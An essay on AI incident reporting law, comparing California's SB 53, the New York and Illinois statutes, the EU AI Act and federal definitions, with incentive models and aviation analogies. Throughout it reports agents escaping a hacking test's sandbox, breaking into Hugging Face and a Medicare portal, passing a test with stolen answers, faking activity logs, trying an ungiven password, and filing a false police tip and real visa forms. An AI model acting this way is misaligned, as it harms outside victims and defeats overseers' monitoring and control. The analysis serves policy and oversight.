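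*How are AI agents used?* (2026) measured tool use by monthly downloads. Downloads are only a rough guide, since a company might download a tool once and use it a million times, or download it repeatedly and hardly use it. The data also exclude private tools, which would probably include the hospital's connection to its ordering system. The survey can suggest where incidents are becoming more likely, but it can't detect individual incidents.

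Other public sources start from the harm. Incident monitors such as the AI Incident Database collect press reports, so they contain only what somebody has noticed and published. Complaints to regulators can arrive earlier, but the patient with the allergic reaction would complain about the hospital because she had never heard of the model. Security data, such as reports of break-ins and unusual network traffic, can reveal an attack within days but may not identify the model behind it. When Hugging Face went to law enforcement, it knew about the attack but not which model was behind it.

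Governments' own system logs also deserve more attention. If the State Department or the Philadelphia police had checked submitted forms for signs of automation, someone might have asked who was sending them, though the check would not have shown that Claude was responsible.

### Models that leave no central record

A developer can monitor a model only if it runs on the developer's servers. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer receives no transcripts, raises no alerts and can't switch the model off. If fifty hospitals ran a downloaded model and each had one failed login, nobody could see all fifty failures.

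For some users this is an advantage. A hospital may want a model that never sends patient records to another company, and Hugging Face used a model on its own computers to investigate the July attack. But the loss of oversight is serious. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm, a program that spreads itself between machines, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released one, the first evidence would be on the victims' machines, and the model's developer might not know about it until the news reported it.

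Download counts show how popular a model is, but not what people do with it. A cloud computing company may know which customers use a lot of processing power without knowing which models they run. To find out, it would need to inspect the customers' work, which would bring back the privacy problem on a larger scale.

Matias and Zhang conclude that incident reporting should cover the whole supply chain, because developers of open-weight models have difficulty observing incidents. The chain includes the businesses that build agents from a model and the organisations that use those agents. If the hospital's supply agent ran on a downloaded model, only the hospital's own log would record the failed login, so any report would have to come from the hospital.

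## Deciding which events must be reported

No state's frontier AI law would require a report of the hospital agent's failed login, and probably none would require one for the successful login months later. California might require a report only after the patient's allergic reaction, and only if the reaction counts as an injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model. California's reporting threshold, the set of conditions an event must meet before someone has to report it, consists mostly of harm that has already happened.

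### What American rules count as an incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists four categories of these incidents, three of which depend on actual harm.

| Category | Event | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury |
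| Catastrophe | A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | A frontier model escapes control | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | None, but the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

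Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk must involve particular kinds of conduct as well as large-scale harm. The conduct includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, and a model evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

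*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments to the bill added the words "death or bodily injury" to the reporting categories for model weights and loss of control. Without those words, a developer would have had to report a model's theft upon discovering it, whereas under the law as passed it can wait until the thief's use of the model injures someone.

SB 53 covers internal use. According to Counsel Stack, a report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. But the same threshold applies to an employee who sees an agent escape inside the company, so most escapes would not qualify.

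Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term the same way California does. Both laws take effect at the start of 2027. Developers therefore won't have to apply three different tests, but an event that doesn't meet California's threshold won't meet the other two either.

No general federal law requires AI companies to disclose dangerous incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors, and that every state requires notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. These rules cover an AI incident only if it is also a material cybersecurity incident or leaks such data, so a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

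The voluntary federal definition of a control incident is much broader. NIST, NSA and CISA base it on an agent's "significant uninstructed actions", and include actions that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether in development, testing or use.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed. The result may still be a cybersecurity incident. That term concerns the system under attack, whereas "control incident" concerns the AI system that caused the problem. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

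A control near miss is an event that did not result in a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The hospital agent's failed login was at least a near miss, and it was arguably already a control incident because the agent had gone beyond its task by trying the password. Any law that treated near misses differently from incidents would need a rule for classifying cases like this.

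### Europe's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". As DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, it covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
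- serious harm to property or the environment

This is broader than the American state definition, since it includes harm to rights and sets no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. Because it includes the word "indirectly", the allergic patient's reaction could qualify if it was serious, even though a nurse gave her the drug. But DLA Piper notes that the act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined, and that companies have criticised it for this.

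Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Their duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The break-in at Hugging Face therefore happened about three weeks before the AI Office could enforce the reporting duty.

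A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the act. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code's reporting commitment covers the whole life of a model and includes a category that the act's definition lacks, a "serious cybersecurity breach", which can be a cyberattack or the theft of weights. A theft of weights can therefore be reportable under the code before anyone is hurt.

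*Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, published by Better Regulation, sets a separate duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. They must report a serious incident to the national authority where it happened once they have established that the system caused it or that a causal link is reasonably likely. In July 2026 the EU amended the act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty will therefore have little to apply to before then. An agent that orders hospital supplies would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

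### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

The three harm-based state categories clearly don't apply, because OpenAI's agents injured nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category is deception, which Arnold and Llerena analysed in July, within days of OpenAI's acknowledgement. They divided it into three elements, all of which an event must meet.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might just have used every available means of solving the task, and no public account had then established whether they tried to hide their actions. Better evidence came in August. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.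 Faking a log deceives whoever relies on it for monitoring, so this element now looks much easier to meet.

**SB 53 excludes deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test the agents were in, but that test, ExploitGym, was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena therefore consider the requirement that the deception occur outside such an evaluation arguably met. Theirs is the more natural reading, because otherwise a developer could avoid the category by labelling any risky activity an evaluation.

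Arnold and Llerena think the hardest element to satisfy is **materially increased catastrophic risk**. Better hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than a disaster that kills 50 people. However, deception is the only category that does not require harm, so the limited damage should matter little. The statute also lists a model evading its developer's control as one route to catastrophe, and the agents did evade OpenAI's control. But the law does not specify how much additional risk is "material".

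California officials concluded that no report was necessary. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, so he could not have taken the faked logs into account. Even considering the logs, the office could reasonably reach the same conclusion because of the third element.

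More generally, Arnold and Llerena argue that a company often cannot tell whether an event involved real deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it. A report is supposed to start that investigation, but under the deception category the company needs its results to know whether it must report.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. He has an interest in that conclusion, but the late amendments give it some support. If SB 53 had kept loss of control as a category without the injury condition, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the intrusion was exempt.

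European law is also unclear on whether the attack had to be reported. Fischer and Presta (2026) argue in *AI Goes Off Script* that the EU AI Act's definition may not cover it, since it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

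Whether the act covers testing is also disputed. Lawyers say its research exemption applies to tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If they are right, the code goes further than the act it is based on, because the code is meant to cover a model's whole life. The exemption would fit OpenAI's unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which some customers already had.

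OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. The office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. It sent its first requests to developers on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can use an information request to get the facts without settling whether the original report was compulsory, but it must first know that something happened.

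The federal definition is the only one that clearly fits the intrusion. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but had not told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. Their actions were significant and uninstructed, and the agents defeated the controls that isolated the test. But the agencies published the definition three months after the intrusion, and following it is voluntary.

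### The police tip, the visa forms and the Medicare portal

The other 2026 cases fit the definitions for compulsory reporting even less well. In the table, "EU" means the duty for general-purpose models, since none of these events involved a clearly high-risk system.

| Case | California, New York, Illinois | EU serious incident | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | California officials say no; deception is arguable | Disputed | Yes |
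| Philadelphia police tip | No. Nobody was hurt, and the model misled the police, not its developer | Probably not, as it did no known serious harm | Uncertain. Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms |
| Visa applications | No. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic | Probably not, as officials processed none of them | Probably. The task was to use a practice form |
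| Medicare portal | Probably not. It is uncertain whether the agent deceived OpenAI | Uncertain. The code covers cyberattacks, but this one was in Australia | Probably, if nobody told the agent to break in |

SB 53's deception category is too narrow to cover the police tip, because it includes deception of the developer but not of the police. The federal definition fits the case better, though not perfectly. It includes implicit limits, and a ban on lying to the police was arguably one of them. One could also argue, less convincingly, that the model was following instructions, because Anthropic had asked it to make up and carry out tasks on web pages. Whether a single tip that went to a spam folder was "significant" is a matter of judgement.

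In the visa case Hoefer describes, the practice form failed to load and the model went looking for the real one. One incomplete application might not be significant, but twenty over several months are harder to dismiss. A reporting threshold applied to each event separately could miss a series like this.

The lack of a clear duty to report may have affected how OpenAI handled the Medicare breach. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. But at least half of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach, and no reporting threshold could have prevented that part.

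Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the state definition. The definition may still be right, because a law about catastrophes should produce few reports in a year without one. But California also wanted SB 53 to generate evidence for future policy. In the year's best-known case, the evidence came from the victim, OpenAI's own disclosures and investigators OpenAI had let in.

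### Three ways to close the gap

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, recommends expanding mandatory reporting to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses. Kara points out that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the developers themselves.

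OpenAI's early warnings are the best argument for this proposal. One of its teams saw forbidden internet access around May 26. If companies had been required to report control incidents within 15 days of discovery, as California requires for critical safety incidents, OpenAI would have had to file a report by about June 10, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even if officials had done nothing with the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to classify the event and write it down, and the leaders who restarted the tests in July might then have known about it.

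Including internal use matters as much as including near misses. A year before the Hugging Face intrusion, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argued for a compulsory reporting system to counter AI threats to national security, treating frontier AI as comparable to nuclear power and aviation. The proposed system would begin only after deployment. A system with that limit could have missed the intrusion, however low its threshold for harm.

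Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on which information is most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. An event could qualify if it was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would count even if they harmed nobody. Deception alone would be enough to trigger a report, but it would no longer be required.

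This test favors useful reports. Officials learn that an agent can escape from a test environment the first time it happens, and they learn much less from the fiftieth escape by the same route. But a developer would have to guess what would surprise an official, and a company that had seen many escapes might stop finding them surprising before the government had heard of one. A vague standard is also hard to enforce. Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency refine the list of reportable events by regulation, adding new kinds and dropping those it already understands. Companies would then have a definite list to follow, but only if the agency kept it up to date.

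The Frontier Model Forum wants definitions of the events companies must report to be tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm, and written with advice from those companies. It would leave near misses and other less severe events to voluntary channels. It argues that too broad a definition will produce so many reports that the serious ones are hidden, and that companies will each interpret a vague one differently, leaving officials unable to compare the results. The Forum also warns that companies will share less with one another if doing so can trigger a duty to report.

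These are good reasons to write a precise definition, but they don't show that reporting near misses should stay voluntary. A rule could be both broad and precise, for example by covering every case in which an agent in a closed test reaches the open internet. The warning about sharing is more serious, because a badly written reporting duty could discourage conversations that already take place.

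Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the voluntary channels work. The Forum reported in May that its members' first year of sharing had led to concrete safety improvements, but it did not give the number of reports. Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had described the details of the scheme's implementation and use as unclear. The summer's incidents have since weakened the Forum's case. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, Google did not tell the public for nearly two months, until the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. Google may have told other developers earlier, but a voluntary channel among companies would not have informed officials.

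| | GovAI | Arnold and Llerena | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a compulsory report | Incidents and near misses, including in internal use | Events likely to change the understanding of risk | Events that meet specific thresholds or types of harm |
| Agents' forbidden internet access in May | Reportable | Reportable, if the company recognised its importance | Probably voluntary |
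| Main weakness | May produce too many reports | Needs an agency to define it | Depends on companies' willingness |

All three proposals focus on frontier developers, so they leave out much of the supply chain that Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover. Matias and Zhang note that half of the agent tools people had downloaded by early 2026 were for use in unconstrained environments, and that most of these could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

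### How many reports can an office read?

If the reporting threshold is high, officials will learn little they don't already know. A disaster that kills 50 people will be on the news before the developer files a report. The report may still explain what the model did, but it will come too late to serve as a warning.

A low threshold, by contrast, can take up much of a regulator's staff time. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are 300 times as common as events that cause harm. Suppose developers have 20 harmful events and 6,000 near misses a year. If an official needs 90 hours to deal with a harmful event and three hours for a near miss, the harmful events take 1,800 hours, or about one person's working year. The near misses take 18,000 hours, or ten more people. The Next Web reported that the EU unit that polices general-purpose models had 36 people when it gained its enforcement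 powers, so this work would occupy nearly a third of its staff.

The ratio of 300 is only a rough guide. It does not come from AI, and an agent that attempts thousands of actions an hour could produce far more near misses than a hospital ward does. The ratio also depends on what counts as a near miss. If every blocked attempt to open a forbidden file counts, a single test run could generate hundreds of reports. A rule limited to cases where an agent got past at least one control would produce far fewer but more useful reports.

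A low reporting threshold also burdens companies. Engineers who write reports about trivial events have less time to fix serious ones. A company that expects paperwork from every alert has a reason to build a less sensitive monitor, so a low threshold could reduce the number of hazards detected.

### Sorting reports by severity

Tiered reporting is meant to avoid both problems by requiring a fast, full report for the worst events and only a line in a periodic summary for minor ones. Arnold and Llerena recommend a similar approach, with light requirements for a wide range of events and more demanding disclosures reserved for the narrow categories in today's laws. Companies could also combine and anonymise some reports.

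With the same invented numbers, suppose ten developers each send a summary of their near misses every three months. An official spends nine hours on each summary and also examines a random 5% of the near misses in detail.

| Rule | What the office handles in a year | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events only | 20 reports | 1 |
| A separate report on every near miss as well | 6,020 reports | 11 |
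| Summaries and a 5% sample of near misses | 20 reports, 40 summaries, 300 sampled cases | 1.7 |

The tiered version takes far less work than reading everything, but it can miss a warning that appears only once, because a single important near miss has a 5% chance of being sampled. A repeated problem is easier to find. If fifty hospitals each had one failed login of the same kind and the developer counted them all, the sample would have about a 72% chance of including at least two.

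The EU's code already has tiers, but they mainly govern timing. More urgent categories need an initial report sooner, and the developer then sends updates and a final report. The initial report covers basic facts such as the dates, the harm and the model involved. A root cause analysis can follow, along with any related patterns from monitoring, including data on near misses, so a company doesn't have to explain an event while it is still trying to stop it. However, near misses are reported only as background to a serious incident, so a developer with many near misses but no serious incident would have nothing to report under this commitment.

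Voluntary reports can form another tier. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Their follow-up, *AI Incidents* (2025), set out what a mandatory report should contain and recommended that the other channels draw on the same content. Common fields would let an official compare a nurse's complaint with a developer's report of the same event. California has a channel for the public, but only for critical safety incidents, so the hospital's IT staff could not use it to report a failed login.

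The United States does not yet have a common severity scale. The three federal agencies advise each company to set its own criteria and scores for control incidents and near misses, and list severity scoring among the areas for future work. According to Hoefer, the White House task force has put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for developers to flag incidents to federal officials. California also has to decide how to sort incident information, which Ziosi and colleagues count among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. If each government and company uses its own scale, the same incident could be rated "moderate" at one developer and "severe" at another.

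Any scale also depends on the judgment of the person who applies it. The OpenAI staff who let the run continue after the June alert would probably have placed that event in one of the lowest tiers. A safer rule would tie the tier to facts that staff can check quickly, such as whether an agent reached the internet, used a password that nobody had given it or altered a log. Under that rule, the agents' forbidden internet access in May would have required a prompt report, even if everyone who saw it thought it was harmless.

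## Getting reports in early and complete

A company that recognises a reportable event still decides when to report it, how much to disclose and, in practice, whether to report it at all. Lawmakers use deadlines and fines to influence these decisions. The American deadlines are fairly short, but the fines are too small to sway a large company that would rather stay silent.

### Deadlines in three states and the EU

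California gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. In all three states, the limit falls to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The EU's code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute.

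The code is voluntary, so the last two EU entries in the table come from Articles 101 and 78 of the AI Act itself.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| First report | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, any link to internal use | Same | Same | Basic facts |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report |
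| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Same, from 2028 | Same, from 2029 | Officials must protect trade secrets |

The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as well as its length. California's deadline runs from discovery of the incident. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, counts from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) includes that starting point and a later one, when the developer determines that there was an incident. The two are joined only by "or", so a company could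 argue that it may wait for the later one. The Illinois wording is better because a developer can't delay the deadline by putting off deciding whether an incident occurred.

OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. A rule like California's would have halved that wait if it had covered the breach, and a 72-hour rule would have cut it to a tenth.

### A short notice first, a full report later

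Officials want reports to be early and complete, but a company knows little in the first days after an incident. OpenAI published its full technical report about six weeks after Hugging Face discovered the July break-in. An official who insisted on a complete report would have had nothing to act on until late August. Even a vague notice in July could have prompted a warning to other possible victims.

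According to Fischer and Presta, the Medicare delay happened because OpenAI treated the two kinds of report as one and waited to finish its internal investigation before sharing its preliminary findings.

The EU's code separates early reporting from complete reporting. After the first report, the developer sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer must report the chain of events, the harm, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective actions. These deadlines look achievable even in a complicated case. If OpenAI's shutdown of the last version of its model on July 29 counted as the resolution, its final report would have been due by September 27, and OpenAI published one a month earlier. A weakness of the code is that a company owes no final report if it never declares the incident resolved.

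The three states require only the short notice. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, so it could send a paragraph within 72 hours, send nothing afterwards and still meet its reporting duty. Officials would know that something had happened but not why. Requiring a final report would be a simple improvement, and it would add little work for companies because a responsible developer investigates its serious incidents anyway.

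Some companies may hesitate to report early because they could get the facts wrong. California and Illinois forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but both exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. An honest and reasonable mistake in an early notice should therefore not violate either law.

### When it pays to report

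Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company R, in staff time, lawsuits and lost customers. If the company hides the incident, there is a chance q that someone finds out, and being caught costs it H. A company that cares only about money reports if

R < q × H.

If R is $10 million and H is only a $1 million fine, reporting never pays, even if the company is certain to be caught. If H is $30 million, reporting pays when q is more than one third.

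The $1 million example assumes that the fine is the only cost of exposure. In practice, a company that is caught also suffers most of the lawsuits and lost sales it was trying to avoid. If exposure brings the same $10 million in costs plus the fine, H is $11 million, and q has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%, for reporting to be the less expensive choice. A small fine can therefore persuade a company to report when a victim already holds the evidence, but it has almost no effect when only the developer can see the incident.

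The next table starts with R at $10 million, q at 20% and H at $30 million, which includes a $1 million fine. All the figures are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Change | R | q | H | Expected cost of hiding (q × H) | Does it pay to report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20% | 30 | 6 | No |
| Fine rises to $3 million | 10 | 20% | 32 | 6.4 | No |
| Fine rises to $25 million | 10 | 20% | 54 | 10.8 | Yes |
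| Outsiders become twice as likely to find out | 10 | 40% | 30 | 12 | Yes |
| Safe harbour removes a fifth of R | 8 | 20% | 30 | 6 | No |
| Safe harbour removes half of R | 5 | 20% | 30 | 6 | Yes |

New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets out the New York limit. The state fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no fine under these provisions if they don't.

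European fines can be much larger. The maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. If the company expected to pay that much when caught, it would be better off reporting even if the chance of being caught were only 2%. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and the company would first argue that it did not have to report the event. That argument is serious even for the Hugging Face intrusion.

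A safe harbour promises reduced or no penalties to companies that report promptly, which lowers R. It must not extend to companies that stay silent until they are caught, because that would lower H as well. Its effect also depends on which costs it removes. If only a fifth of R comes from regulators and the rest from lawsuits and customers, the company in the example is still better off hiding, even with complete immunity from regulators.

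The calculation begins once a company knows about an incident, but the company also chooses how hard to look. When Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its transcripts, it risked finding embarrassing incidents that a less thorough company would have missed. Higher fines for hiding known incidents can discourage companies from looking for them, unless the law also requires monitoring. A safe harbour doesn't have this drawback, because it reduces the risk to a company of finding incidents as well as of reporting them.

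### What reputation adds

Reputation can change both R and H. Customers may forgive a company that admits a fault quickly and leave one that concealed it. This may help explain why Anthropic told the government about the visa applications, which the State Department had not noticed. q was apparently low and the company had no clear legal duty to report, so a narrow calculation would have favoured silence. But Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, and some of its staff would presumably have objected to a cover-up.

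But AI companies partly share a reputation. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. He thinks customers trust airlines more because the government collects accident data and knows how safe flying is per mile. If he is right, AI companies as a group would benefit from honest reporting, but each would still prefer to leave it to its rivals. That is a reason to make at least some reports compulsory.

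### The federal turn from threats to leniency

According to an Axios report relayed by Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure in October and called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalties or means of enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned the following week that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Their first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The demand therefore added nothing definite to H, although a company that sells to the government might still worry about annoying it.

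The task force became more lenient in November, but accounts of what it did differ. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from the software company Emergent, reported that the task force had advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. It cited an unnamed administration official.

EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) relays a more cautious account of the task force's November 12 meeting from Reuters. Reuters reported that members discussed standards for developers' incident reports and ways to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. It described possible approaches, not an adopted rule or a new legal protection. The change of tone is therefore fairly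 well established, but the 12-month limit and its application to AI developers come from Emergent's account.

Even if Emergent is right, the advice would have a limited effect. Advice from a task force doesn't bind state attorneys general or people who sue. The time limit would also exclude some of the incidents that are hardest to find. Suppose the 12 months end in November 2027, and an agent breaks into a company in June of that year. If the developer takes seven months to notice, as Anthropic did with its January break-in, it will report in January 2028 and get no protection. A safe harbour should cover any incident that a company reports promptly after discovering it, whenever the incident happened.

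The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already limits companies' liability when they share certain technical signs of an attack with one another or with the government. But it is due to expire on December 11, 2026, and would give little protection to a company reporting an incident like the false police tip, which involved no attack.

A federal reporting system could eventually save companies from filing several versions of the same report. All three state laws let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's reporting rules if officials have designated it as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept only a standard that also requires independent audits.

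### Aviation's safe harbour

The best-known model for a safe harbour is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs it with funding from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA confidential accounts of mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA removes details that identify people before sharing the reports, and has no power to punish anyone.

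Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations forbids the FAA to use these reports, or information it gets from them, to punish the people involved, unless the reports concern an accident or a crime. When the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar, it promises in Advisory Circular 00-46 not to fine a pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent, such as straying into the wrong airspace, and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

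Some AI proposals borrow from this system. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a confidential federal reporting hub, probably at NIST, modelled partly on the FAA's arrangements. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for candid, early reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a broader bargain, in which companies get immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits and transparency.

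But ASRS protects individuals in a very large industry, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. Thousands of pilots could have written an anonymous report about a missed altitude, but if an office removes a company's name from a report about agents escaping from a hacking test, rivals may still guess within minutes who sent it. The company also has more to lose than a pilot who risks a licence, because the report may reveal how it trains or tests its models.

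Pilots also have a stronger reason to report than AI developers do. Controllers, radar or another crew may have picked up the same mistake, so a report protects the pilot against a penalty that is reasonably likely. A developer may be the only one with evidence of an agent's near miss, in which case q is close to zero and immunity is worth very little to it. Aviation's safe harbour also excludes accidents and crimes, and these exclusions would be difficult to apply to AI agents. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. But Fischer and Presta point out that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, so it's unclear who, if anyone, commits a crime when an agent acts by itself.

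Two features of ASRS would still transfer well. First, the office that receives reports is separate from the office that punishes. Illinois combines these roles by requiring developers to send their reports to the state's attorney general, the only official who can sue them for a fine. New York's AI office must consider forwarding reports to the state's attorney general. Second, ASRS focuses on reports from individuals. A laboratory engineer could report a near miss without waiting for the company's lawyers to approve, and would be harder to identify among thousands of AI workers than a company would be among five or six. This would work only if the law protected the engineer from the employer as well as from the government.

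A safe harbour can also give companies less reason to prevent incidents if reporting one cancels every consequence. Aviation avoids much of this problem by excluding deliberate violations and repeat offenders. An AI safe harbour could reduce the penalty for an unexpected escape, but not for a second escape through a weakness the company had already reported and failed to fix.

### Confidentiality and the fear of lawsuits

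Under the three state laws, rivals and journalists cannot get incident reports through a public-records request, which lowers R. But other developers and users lose a chance to protect themselves. Suppose California's office receives a report in February 2027 about a tendency like the one in the hospital's supply agent. The next anonymised summary is not due until January 2028, so a second hospital could run the same agent for 11 months without a warning. A better arrangement would protect the company's secrets but let officials publish the hazard and its remedy quickly.

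A public-records exemption doesn't protect the company's own files from a court order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Bloomberg Government that incident reporting could lead to litigation, and that a policy that did so would be unlikely to be adopted. Hoefer explains that companies are afraid because a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Those details can help prevent the next incident, but they can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what the company knew.

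Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, replied that a well-designed system reduces the risk of litigation. A company that is sued has to show that it acted reasonably, and it can point to its record of taking part in safety monitoring, learning from incidents and making improvements.

Jeanmarie's reply works for companies that fix the problems they report. It won't reassure a company that reported a problem and then did too little to fix it, or one whose report reveals that staff had ignored warnings, and those are the reports officials most need. Still, a company's internal messages would often reveal the same facts in court, so the report may add less legal risk than companies fear.

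Lawmakers could keep the report out of court while letting victims prove the same facts from other evidence. The patient who had the allergic reaction could still sue and demand the developer's transcripts, but she couldn't use its report to the state as an admission of fault. This would lower R somewhat while still letting her seek compensation. A general immunity from lawsuits would lower R further, but she would then bear the cost of an injury she did nothing to cause.

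### Employees who report their own company

Staff can raise q even when nobody outside has any evidence. Suppose 20 employees know about a hidden incident, and each has an independent 3% chance of telling someone outside. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. If only 5 of them would consider telling anyone, the chance is about 14%. With R at $10 million and H at $30 million, the company reports in the first case and stays silent in the second.

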